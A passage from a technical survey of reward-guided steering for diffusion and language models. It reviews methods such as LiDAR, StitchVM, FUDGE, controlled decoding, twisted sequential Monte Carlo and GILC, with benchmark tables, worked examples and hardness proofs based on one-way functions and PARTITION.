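| SANA-Sprint | Weighted Diamond Map | 0.83 | 10 |
| FLUX flow map | unsteered | 0.57 | 11 |
| FLUX flow map | guidance with one preview | 0.74 | 46 |
| FLUX flow map | best-of-N | 0.75 | 703 |
| FLUX flow map | Weighted Diamond Map | 0.79 | 483 |

On SANA-Sprint, a small, very fast model, the method beat best-of-N in less time. On FLUX, it took ten times as long as guidance with one deterministic preview and gained another 0.05. Holderrieth and colleagues warn that the estimates become very noisy when the base model rarely produces high-reward outputs.

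In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately use only one deterministic preview and do not try to sample from the reward-tilted distribution. Their method can steer FLUX with as few as three function evaluations, but it reduces diversity. In a one-dimensional Gaussian example with a prior variance of 1, β = 1 and the reward −(x − a)², the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.33, while their method's output has a variance of 0.002. Stopping the guidance early recovers some of the lost diversity.

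### Cheap previews without a backward pass

All the previews so far start from the current noisy state, so the sampler has to draw new ones at every step. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, avoid this with a method called LiDAR. It draws a set of rough finished images from the prompt before sampling begins, typically 50 images in five steps each, and scores them once. By Bayes' rule, the noisy likelihood is also an average over these images, weighted by how likely noising is to turn each one into x_t:

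h_t(x_t) ≈ Σ k(x_t | xᵢ) · exp(r(xᵢ)/β) / Σ k(x_t | xᵢ)

Since k is a known Gaussian density, the gradient has a simple formula:

∇ log h_t(x_t) ≈ Σ (vᵢ − uᵢ) · xᵢ / s

Here uᵢ is the share of image i in the denominator, and vᵢ is its share in the numerator. Suppose two images, x₁ and x₂, are equally far from x_t and have exponentiated rewards of 1 and 3. The shares u are ½ and ½, the shares v are ¼ and ¾, and the gradient is ¼(x₂ − x₁)/s, so the sample moves away from the worse image and towards the better one. This calculation doesn't require running any network, and every further image for the same prompt can reuse the previews.

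The experiments used a very strong tilt, equivalent to β = 0.0002, so a difference of 0.01 in reward changes the relative weight of two images by a factor of e⁵⁰. The guidance therefore points almost entirely toward the higher-reward image, unless the other image is much closer to x_t.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, make this choice explicit and need no separate previews. They generate several particles in parallel, apply the reward to their denoised estimates and pull every particle towards the best one:

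guidance for particle i = (x̂₀ of the best particle − x̂₀ of particle i) / s

They show that a weighted estimate like LiDAR's approaches this one as β approaches 0, if it uses the denoised estimates instead of finished samples. The method moves the other particles instead of replacing them, as resampling would.

Both methods were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 steps and ImageReward as the steering reward. Each score is the average over a prompt's four images, and each time is for generating all four. DATE is a gradient method that also adjusts the prompt's embedding.

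| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Best four of five | 0.180 | 0.453 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Universal guidance | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 | 28.2 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.438 | 32.9 | 24.7 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

Universal guidance raised the steering reward but made the images match their prompts less closely, while LiDAR and Best-of-N Guidance improved both. On the larger model SDXL, LiDAR reached DATE's best GenEval score 9.5 times as fast as DATE did.

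Best-of-N Guidance has a smaller advantage when the user wants only the best image. For the best of four images, it raised the GenEval score from 0.525 to 0.555 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.696 to 0.700 on FLUX. On SDXL with 50 steps, ordinary best-of-4 was slightly better. For each new base model, users also have to find guidance steps that are neither too early nor too late.

### A network trained for one reward

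*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* uses a separate network to judge noisy images directly, as the 2021 classifier did. Its method, StitchVM, builds this network by connecting the first layers of the diffusion model, which already handle noisy inputs, to the last layers of a reward network trained on clean images. It chooses where to join them by fitting a linear map between many pairs of layers and keeping the pair with the smallest error. The joined network then learns to predict, from a noisy image, the reward that the original reward network gives the clean one. This takes about 10 GPU-hours at 512×512 pixels and needs no labels.

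The network learns to predict the average reward because training on the soft value was less stable. In the example with exponentiated rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 20, the average reward is 0.75β, while the soft value is 1.75β. Under a strong tilt, even a perfectly trained network therefore gives too little weight to rare good outcomes.

The stitched networks kept most of their accuracy on noisy images. On pairs of clean images, HPSv3, a large preference model, picked the one people preferred 85.5% of the time. Its stitched version did so 84.5% of the time at a noise level of 0.5 and 75.7% of the time at 0.9, where 1 is pure noise.

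StitchVM also made DPS faster, because the gradient no longer passes through the whole diffusion model and image decoder. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2 as the reward, the time per image fell from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56.4 to 26.0 GB. The held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.96 to 1.22. In Feynman–Kac steering with four particles, StitchVM's network was fast enough that each particle's next step could be chosen from several candidates, and GenEval rose from 0.62 to 0.69.

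### Training for a reward or for a base model

| Method | What developers train | When the reward changes | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Flow Map, Posterior Diamond Map | one-step model of the completions | reuse it | train again |
| Weighted Diamond Map | nothing, if a flow map exists | reuse the flow map | use the new model's flow map |
| LiDAR | nothing | score the previews again | draw new previews |
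| Best-of-N Guidance | nothing | no preparation | retune the guided steps |
| StitchVM | network that predicts the reward | train again | usually train again |

StitchVM and the 2021 classifier combine the prior and the reward in one network, so changing either can make the network outdated. However, a StitchVM network built on a smaller generator can sometimes guide a larger one. A Meta Flow Map learns only the distribution of completions, which depends on the prior, and keeps the reward as a separate function of finished outputs. For three base models and ten rewards, a developer would need three Meta Flow Maps or up to thirty StitchVM networks.

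The stitched network requires less work during sampling because one evaluation replaces a set of previews. Potaptchik and colleagues count five times as many evaluations for steering with one preview as for unsteered sampling, and 129 times as many for steering with 32 previews. Training for a reward is therefore most worthwhile when that reward will steer very many outputs. A Meta Flow Map suits users who often change the reward, or who want to try one before training for it.

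## Steering language models one token at a time

Most language models generate text from left to right. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the sampler draws one token and appends it to the text. A half-finished sample is a prefix, the beginning of a text. It contains no noise, and later steps add to it without changing it.

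### Tuning as Bayesian inference

Developers often use reinforcement learning to adapt language models to human preferences. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising the reward alone is a flawed objective, because its optimum is a model that always writes the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective does not favour variety. Developers therefore usually add the KL penalty, which changes the optimum to the reward-tilted distribution π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

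Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence from the reward. Tuning with the penalty is variational inference, since it searches for the weights whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from π.

On this view, defining π and approximating it are separate tasks. A developer can approximate π by changing the weights or by drawing steered samples from the original model. Steering can fail because the reward misrepresents what people want or, separately, because the outputs don't follow π.

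The argument describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view did not explain the observation that reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact relation at the optimum. By the definition of π, log(π(x)/p(x)) equals r(x)/β − log Z. Its average under π is KL(π ‖ p), and its average under p is −KL(p ‖ π). Subtracting the second from the first gives

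E_π[r] − E_p[r] = β · (KL(π ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π))

If the reward is Gaussian under the prior, the two divergences are equal and the gain is √(2 · Var(r) · KL(π ‖ p)), which has the observed square-root form.

No method can gain more reward than π at the same divergence from the prior. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit for a safety task and a summarisation task, using only samples from the base model. Best-of-N sampling came close to the limit, although it has to generate N texts for each answer. Models tuned with the common training algorithms PPO, GRPO and DPO gained considerably less reward at the same divergence.

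### The exact rule for the next token

Let s be a prefix, v a possible next token and sv the prefix with v added. The probability of s under the tilted distribution is the sum over all finished texts x that begin with s:

π(s) = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z = p(s) · h(s) / Z

Here h(s) = E[exp(r(x)/β) | s] is the expected exponentiated reward of the base model's continuations. It corresponds to the noisy likelihood for images. Dividing π(sv) by π(s) gives the steered probability of the next token:

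π(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

The sampler multiplies each token's probability by the expected exponentiated reward of the continuations that follow it. Dividing by h(s), which is the same for every token, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose two tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and their chances of leading to a text with the wanted property are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying each token's probability by its chance gives 0.14 and 0.24, and dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives steered probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.63. If the base model then writes the rest without steering, steering this one token raises the chance of the property from 38% to 58%. Applying the exact rule to all later tokens as well raises it to 100%.

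This calculation needs no gradient because the vocabulary is finite. A text sampler can score each token and normalise the result exactly, so the only approximation is in h. An image sampler can move to infinitely many next states, so classifier guidance also replaces log h with a linear approximation, which requires the gradient of log h.

The disadvantage is that the sampler cannot revise a token once it is chosen. After a bad choice, it can only look for the best way to continue, whereas an image diffusion model adjusts the whole picture at every step and may repair an early mistake. Being unable to revise would do no harm if the sampler used the exact h, which already accounts for every continuation, but early errors can do serious harm when h is estimated.

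### FUDGE and classifiers for unfinished texts

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, estimate h for a property such as formality by training a classifier on unfinished texts. They label every prefix of each training text by whether the complete text has the property. This corresponds to training an image classifier on noisy images. If the texts come from the base model, the ideal classifier outputs exactly h. To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens most likely under the base model.

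Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will meet the goal, it can favour a token that helps only later. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but the rhyme had to fall on the tenth syllable, so FUDGE wrote the two-syllable word "pretty" first.

Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with fine-tuning and with PPLM, an earlier method that uses gradients to change the model's internal activations. A couplet counted as valid if its second line had the right metre and rhyme and ended a sentence. The score in the topic test was the average number of different words used from a held-out list of topic-related words.

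| Method | Valid couplets | Perplexity of couplets | Topic score | Perplexity of topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0% | 44.3 | 0.22 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 21% | 55.8 | 0.28 | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 0% | 60.8 | 0.48 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 70.9 | 0.59 | 40.7 |

The couplets became less fluent, as expected, because the base model almost never satisfies the constraint by itself. The topic texts stayed nearly as fluent as before. The fine-tuned model's low perplexity is misleading because its texts were repetitive. Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, against 45% of PPLM's, and found them slightly more fluent. FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

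Users can combine properties by adding the log-probabilities from several classifiers, but this is exact only if the properties are independent given the prefix. The couplet test used one classifier each for metre, rhyme and sentence endings. Users can also replace the base model with another that uses the same tokens, but h depends on the base model's continuations, so the old classifier may be less accurate for the new model. Yang and Klein did not multiply the classifier's output by a guidance scale, because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

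Steering can preserve the base model's strengths. In one test, FUDGE raised the average formality of Spanish–English translations from 0.45 to 0.51 and their BLEU score, which measures agreement with reference translations, from 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.96 but lowered the BLEU score to 7.9, because the rewriting often lost the original meaning.

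### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extend the approach to general rewards. They train a prefix scorer V(s) to predict the average reward of the base model's continuations, and sample the next token with probability proportional to

p(v | s) · exp(V(sv)/β)

They prove that this is the best choice for an objective that considers one token at a time and assumes the base model writes the rest. This choice differs from the exact rule because V is the average reward, not the soft value. If one token leads to a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability and another always leads to 2, controlled decoding with β = 1 treats them alike, while the exact rule favours the first by a factor of 3.8.

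One way to train the scorer is to let the base model finish many texts and fit V to their rewards at every prefix. The other, called CD-Q, relies on the fact that the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one token longer:

V(s) = Σ p(v | s) · V(sv)

CD-Q can therefore learn from texts that the base model did not write. Its predictions of response length were much less noisy than the first method's.

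Mudgal and colleagues also use the scorer to choose among blocks of text. The sampler draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats until the text is complete. When the reward was reply length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. The bound for best-of-N helps explain this, because one choice among 6 can add at most 0.96 to the divergence, so three can add up to 2.9, as much as one choice among 50. A user also sees the first words after one block instead of waiting for complete replies.

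The results were weaker when the reward measured how helpful and harmless the replies were. Steering single tokens improved little on the tuned models, and selecting blocks helped substantially but did not match best-of-N. The scorer was probably too inaccurate. It identified the reply that people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from. Smaller blocks, which use the scorer more often, generally gave a worse trade-off between reward and divergence.

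The scorer transferred well. Mudgal and colleagues trained it for the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and used it to steer two other versions, with results similar to best-of-N. It also worked on a model already tuned with DPO. At a total divergence of about 5, the tuned model needed 8 candidate blocks to match the untuned model with 32.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine token-by-token steering with the resampling used in Feynman–Kac steering. Each particle is an unfinished text. A learned function ψ(s), called a twist, estimates h(s), and the sampler draws each next token with probability proportional to p(v | s) · ψ(sv). It then multiplies the particle's weight by

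Σ p(v | s) · ψ(sv) / ψ(s)

With exact twists, this ratio is always 1. Suppose ψ gave the prefix in the two-token example 0.5, but correctly gave 0.2 and 0.8 after the two possible next tokens. The ratio is then 0.38/0.5 = 0.76, so the particle loses some of the weight it gained from the earlier overestimate. As in Feynman–Kac steering, the last step uses the true reward, so poor twists do not prevent convergence to π. Resampling can drop a text that has gone wrong but cannot edit it.

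Zhao and colleagues train the twists by raising ψ on prefixes of texts drawn from the tilted distribution, or an approximation to it, and lowering ψ on prefixes sampled using the current twists. The two changes cancel on average once both kinds of prefix have the same distribution.

They also measured sampling accuracy directly, which few studies of steering do. They estimated the KL divergence between the steered distribution q and π. Only the log Z term in KL(q ‖ π) is hard to compute. The particle weights give a lower bound on log Z, and including one exact sample from π among the particles gives an upper bound. With enough particles, the two bounds nearly meet.

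The table compares single samples, without resampling, from small models. The toxic stories came from a 33-million-parameter model and the one-star reviews from GPT-2 Medium. PPO and DPG tune the model's weights. DPG is designed to minimise KL(π ‖ q), which is large when texts that are likely under π have very low probability under q.

| Method | Stories: KL(q ‖ π) | Stories: KL(π ‖ q) | Reviews: KL(q ‖ π) | Reviews: KL(π ‖ q) |
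|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

On the stories, steering with learned twists was about as accurate as tuning, and it was more accurate on the reviews. It did worse on a third task, filling in the 15 tokens before a given ending, where its KL(q ‖ π) was 23.9, compared with 13.3 for DPG.

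Another test targeted stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Sampling one from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Resampling made the base model's proposals work, but only with many particles. Using the twists to choose tokens as well required far fewer particles, and resampling then brought no further benefit.

### Current models and selective steering

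Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply this approach to the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. In their first comparison, they steer every token of a Qwen3-1.7B model that had not been tuned for chat. A different reward model scored the replies, though it belongs to the same family as the one used for steering.

| Steering signal | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
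|---|---|---|
| None | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| Reward model applied to the prefix (ARGS) | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Short continuations, then the reward (Transfer Q*) | −4.52 | −2.94 |
| Scorer trained on every prefix separately | 12.99 | 3.13 |
| Scorer trained on the average over prefixes | 16.25 | 5.53 |

ARGS scores unfinished replies with a reward model meant for complete ones, and it made the replies much less helpful. A classifier trained on clean images fails in a similar way on noisy ones.

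Hu and colleagues obtained their best scorer by training it so that its average value across a reply's prefixes matched the final reward. This worked better than training the value of every prefix to match that reward, but it does not guarantee that V(s) is the expected reward. A scorer could fit perfectly by giving every incomplete prefix a value of 0 and the complete reply a value equal to the reward times the number of tokens. The support for this scorer is therefore empirical, and the steered replies need not follow the tilted distribution.

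The exact rule steers every token, but Hu and colleagues found that leaving many tokens unsteered gave better results. They steer only where the base model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy −Σ p(v | s) · log p(v | s). Steering 20% to 80% of the tokens usually worked best. They suggest that steering the rest adds noise from the scorer and disrupts the base model's predictions. Steering about 20% of the tokens typically matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. With 20% to 40% of the tokens steered, the untuned Qwen3 models matched their officially tuned versions on most benchmarks. The untuned Llama-3 models matched their tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because the base models were less fluent.

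Entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens matter. The best entropy threshold was usually around 1. In the two-token example the entropy is 0.61, so a sampler with that threshold would not steer the choice, even though the choice changes the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a token can matter a great deal even when the model is confident about it.

All these methods choose among tokens that are already likely under the base model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by using the reward model's gradient to insert a few tokens that nudge the text towards a higher reward.

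### Filling in many tokens at once

Discrete diffusion models such as MDLM fill in several masked positions per step. In the common version, a filled position stays fixed, as in left-to-right generation. But the number of possible next states grows exponentially with the number of masked positions, so the sampler can no longer score them all, and gradients become useful again.

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, present a method, GILC, that needs no training. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a probability for every token at every masked position. GILC then works as follows:

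1. Draw several complete sequences from these predictions, choosing each position independently.
2. Apply the reward to the sequences.
3. Compute how the average reward would change with the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.
4. Add this gradient, divided by β, to the logits.
5. Fill in some positions using the corrected probabilities.

Drawing a token is not differentiable, so GILC uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. GILC does not pass the gradient through the diffusion model, where Dou and colleagues found it to be numerically unstable. A second version of GILC needs only reward values and makes tokens from sequences with above-average rewards more likely.

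GILC approximates the soft value by the average reward. This is accurate when β is large and the tilt is weak, although Dou and colleagues recommend it for small β. Drawing positions independently adds another error, since tokens that are plausible separately may not fit together.

The main tests were on DNA that activates genes in a type of liver cell and proteins that should be stable and fold into a given shape. A predictor not used for steering evaluated the DNA activity and protein stability.

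| Method | DNA activity | Accessible DNA | Successful proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 1.5% | 34.4% |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| Best-of-N | 3.73 | 35.8% | 54.7% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 4.15 | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| SVDD | 4.84 | 51.9% | 65.0% |
| DRAKES (fine-tuned) | 5.61 | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GILC, reward values only | 5.21 | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| GILC, reward gradient | 7.04 | 95.2% | 82.4% |

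With the reward gradient, GILC outperformed even the fine-tuned model. On the DNA task, it ran the diffusion model once and the reward five times per step, while best-of-N, sequential Monte Carlo and SVDD ran each 20 times. Classifier guidance did poorly despite its specially trained network. One likely reason is that it uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a mask with a token, which is a large change, unlike a slight adjustment to an image's pixels.

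The gradient version made proteins more stable but lowered the share predicted to fold into the right shape from 90.9% without steering to 84.3%. The share was 92.4% with the version that uses only reward values. That version also did better than the gradient version in a test on small molecules, coming closer to the requested value for all six chemical properties.

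## Which tilted distributions can be sampled efficiently

Most of the methods so far either approximate the reward-tilted distribution or need a very large number of particles to reach it. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm is both fast and accurate for every prior and reward. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of d, the number of coordinates in an output. Even without steering, sampling can require about √d successive evaluations of the score, as *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) shows.

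### A posterior as hard as a one-way function

Gupta and colleagues consider m linear measurements of an unknown output x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation η. The tilted distribution is then the posterior, meaning the distribution of outputs given the measured values. Their proof uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Modern cryptography assumes such functions exist.

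In the basic construction, the prior draws a random seed s, a string of −1s and +1s, and outputs s followed by f(s). Such outputs are easy to generate. But if the measurements reveal f(s), any sample from the posterior contains a seed that produces this value, so drawing one inverts f.

This simple prior may not have a good diffusion model, however. At intermediate noise levels, many seeds could have led to the same noisy state, and averaging over them may itself be hard. Gupta and colleagues therefore hide f(s) in fine detail:

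- Each of the first coordinates is a Gaussian centred on +R or −R, depending on one number in s. R is so large that the sign of the coordinate reveals the number.
- Each of the remaining coordinates follows a bell curve restricted to a grid with spacing δ. If the corresponding number in f(s) is +1, the grid consists of the multiples of δ. If it is −1, the grid is shifted by δ/2.

Noise much larger than δ makes the two grids look the same, so the coordinates become practically independent. With less noise, s can still be read from the signs of the first coordinates, so a network can compute f(s) and determine which grids apply. Because R is much larger than δ, at least one of these cases holds at every noise level. A network of moderate size can therefore approximate the score accurately, and unsteered sampling is fast.

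Measuring the remaining coordinates with noise much smaller than δ reveals f(s). A fast posterior sampler, even a rather inaccurate one, would then invert f at least a quarter of the time. The noisy likelihood is the obstacle because the signs of the first coordinates form while the noise is still strong, so exact guidance would already have to push them towards the right seed at that stage.

Rejection sampling, which draws samples from the prior and keeps each with probability proportional to its likelihood, needs roughly (constant/η)^m attempts for typical measured values, which is manageable for a few measurements with moderate noise. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, every posterior sampler takes time exponential in m on some priors, and rejection sampling is close to the best possible method on those priors. For example, guessing a seed of 100 numbers takes about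 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ attempts. The large-particle guarantee of Feynman–Kac steering still holds, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the number of particles required can also be exponential.

### Positive quadratic rewards as mixtures of linear ones

Moitra and colleagues asked which quadratic rewards allow efficient sampling if the sampler has exact scores and all outputs lie in a bounded region. Linear rewards always do, because the shifted-input identity gives the tilted distribution's scores. A reward that grows quadratically in one direction can be reduced to linear ones.

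Let β = 1 and r(x) = (u·x)²/2, where u is a fixed vector. If z is a standard Gaussian number, then for any number c,

exp(c²/2) = E[exp(c·z)]

Physicists know this use of a Gaussian integral as the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform. Setting c = u·x and writing φ for the standard Gaussian density gives

p(x) · exp((u·x)²/2) = ∫ φ(z) · p(x) · exp(z u·x) dz

For each z, the product p(x) · exp(z u·x) is a linear tilt of the prior, apart from its normalising constant Z(z) = E_p[exp(z u·x)]. The target is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, and one can sample it in two steps:

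1. Draw z with a density proportional to φ(z) · Z(z).
2. Draw x from the prior tilted by the linear reward z u·x.

We can check this with a Gaussian prior N(0, 1) and the reward x²/4. Here u = 1/√2 and Z(z) = exp(z²/4), so z has the density of N(0, 2). The linear tilt for a given z is N(z/√2, 1). Averaging over z gives an output with variance 1 + 2/2 = 2. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(x²/4) directly gives the same variance.

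The remaining work is to estimate Z(z). A plain average over samples from the prior can fail because rare outputs may dominate it. Moitra and colleagues increase z from 0 in small steps and, at each step, use samples from the previous linear tilt to estimate the ratio of the new constant to the old one. If |z u·x| is at most 30, Z(z) could be as large as e³⁰, or about 10¹³, but 30 equal steps keep every ratio between 1/e and e.

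Alternating between drawing z given x and x given z would avoid these estimates but can get stuck. Suppose the prior has two clusters, one with positive u·x and one with negative. A positive z makes the positive cluster more likely, and an output from that cluster makes the next z positive again.

When the reward depends on k directions, z has k coordinates, and the grid of values at which the sampler estimates Z grows exponentially with k, so the method is fast only for a few directions. Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling can be intractable for positive quadratic rewards in many directions, because it would solve MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. MAX-CUT is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

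### One negative direction can be enough

A negative quadratic reward, such as −(w·x)², favours outputs for which w·x is close to 0. Moitra and colleagues show that sampling from the resulting tilted distribution can be intractable, even with a single direction w and a simple prior in which every coordinate is −1 or +1 with equal probability.

They use PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be divided into {4, 1} and {3, 2}. If w is the list and each entry of x is +1 or −1 depending on which group the matching number is in, then x is a solution exactly when w·x = 0.

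Now let the reward be −(d + 5) · (w·x)². Every solution has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1. For any other x, w·x is a whole number other than 0, so its weight is at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are fewer than 2^d such x, and their total weight is below

2^d · exp(−(d + 5)) < e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007

If a solution exists, solutions therefore make up more than 99% of the tilted distribution's probability, and a fast sampler would find one almost immediately. The prior does not cause the difficulty, since its coordinates are independent and its exact score has a simple formula.

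Moitra and colleagues note in their abstract that PARTITION is hard only when the numbers can be exponentially large. When the numbers are small, standard methods solve it quickly. The reward in the proof corresponds to measuring w·x with an error that is exponentially small compared with its range, so rejection sampling is slow even though there is only one measurement. The proof does not rule out a fast algorithm for moderate w, though Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely.

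The Hubbard–Stratonovich argument does not extend to negative rewards. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is always convex, and −(w·x)² is not, so no mixture of linear tilts can produce the factor exp(−(w·x)²).

The shifted-input identity does handle some negative quadratic rewards, those of the form a·x − (γ/2)‖x‖². This may seem to contradict the PARTITION result, but such a reward curves equally in all directions, as the training noise does. It therefore only changes the input and noise level at which the denoiser runs, as McDonald showed. Combining a noisy state with a reward for one direction instead gives

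p(x) · exp(x̃·x − (τ/2)‖x‖² − c(w·x)²)

and no choice of x̃ and τ removes the last term. The result is a noisy state with less noise along w than in other directions, which the denoiser has never learned to handle. Training a denoiser on such states would not solve the problem in general. If it could produce exact estimates quickly for the PARTITION prior, an ordinary sampler could use them to solve PARTITION.

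A measurement that is equally precise in all directions confines x to a small ball. A measurement that is precise along one direction confines x to a thin slab, which can contain corners of the hypercube that are far apart. In the PARTITION example, the reward that curves equally in all directions has no effect because ‖x‖² = d at every corner.

### Moving outputs instead of reweighting them

The reward-tilted distribution is optimal because the objective measures distance from the prior by the KL divergence. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, study what happens if the objective uses the squared Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average squared distance over which one has to move the outputs of one distribution to obtain the other. With a penalty of λ per unit, an optimal sampler draws x from the prior and moves it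 to the point y that maximises

r(y) − λ‖y − x‖²

In one example, the prior has two equal clusters, centred on −2 and 2 with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With the KL penalty and β = 1, the left cluster's share of the probability falls from 50% to 11%, and its centre moves to about −1.5. With the Wasserstein penalty and λ = 0.15, every output moves halfway towards 2. Each cluster still has half the probability, but the left one is centred on 0, where the prior's density is about 3% of its peak.

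The penalty also changes which rewards are tractable:

| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | fast | fast |
| Negative quadratic, one direction | can be intractable | fast |
| Convex, few directions | fast | fast |
| Positive quadratic, many directions | can be intractable | can be intractable |

Negative quadratic rewards become easy because the expression to maximise is concave, so it has no misleading local peaks. For r(x) = −c(w·x)² and no limits on y, the answer is a formula:

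y = x − c(w·x)/(λ + c‖w‖²) · w

The moved point has w·y close to 0, but its coordinates are generally no longer −1 or +1, so it does not divide the numbers into two groups and does not solve PARTITION. A Wasserstein penalty can therefore make steering easier by allowing outputs that the prior never produces. For positive quadratic rewards in many directions, the hardness proof uses a fixed limit on the Wasserstein distance instead of a penalty.

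With the KL penalty, the fast methods extend from positive quadratics to any convex reward that depends on a few directions and has a bounded slope. A convex function lies above its tangents. The algorithm combines m tangents into a function slightly above the reward, whose tilt is a mixture of m linear tilts. It samples from this mixture and corrects the difference by rejection, accepting on average at least one in about 2.7m proposals. In one direction, with a slope of at most 1 over the range from −10 to 10, 41 tangents are enough. In five directions, the bound on the number of tangents rises to 41⁵, or about 116 million.

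### Binary rewards as extra coordinates

Because all corners of a hypercube have the same length, the quadratic term in the formula for the completions of a noisy state is constant, so every denoised estimate is the average output under some linear tilt of the prior. McDonald and Bartlett use this in their work on internal guidance to prove that the denoiser for any linear tilt equals the original denoiser at a shifted and rescaled input. The exact denoiser gives the same estimate for different combinations of input length and noise level, which lets them rescale the input to the typical length of noisy training data.

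The result also extends to any reward that takes only the values −1 and +1. If the reward is added to the data as an extra coordinate, tilting by τ times the reward is a linear tilt, however complicated the rule that determines the reward. The rule could even be "the two groups have equal sums", as in PARTITION. This does not make PARTITION easy, because the network first has to learn the joint distribution of outputs and rewards, and if solutions are extremely rare, the training data may not contain any.

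A binary reward makes it easy to check how accurate the tilt is, since a tilt of strength τ multiplies the odds of success by exp(2τ). In the 9×9 Sudoku test, where 5% of the training grids were valid, τ = 3 should give 95%, but the network reached only 87%. On 4×4 Sudoku, which has only 288 valid grids, McDonald and Bartlett could compute the exact denoiser. Among 3,000 valid samples, the sampler with the exact denoiser produced each of the 288 grids about equally often. With the trained network, it produced 287 of them but clearly favoured some. The theorem covers only the exact denoiser, so these errors come from the network.

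### Natural data and imperfect scores

The intractable examples are artificial, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods seem to work fairly well in practice. They conclude that a theory of why these methods work will need assumptions about the data. In *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) suggest that the difficulty may lie only in finding the right region among exponentially many. For the prior that outputs a seed s followed by f(s), a rough estimate of the whole output is enough to identify the seed, and sampling is then easy.

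In medical imaging, older reconstruction methods can supply such an estimate. Xun and colleagues prove that, with that estimate, posterior sampling is fast if the prior is close to log-concave around the true output, roughly meaning that it has no separate peaks there. If any algorithm, however slow, can usually recover the output to within a distance r, theirs usually recovers it to within 2r. They expect the distribution of real images to be much better behaved than the cryptographic prior, but do not prove that it meets their condition.

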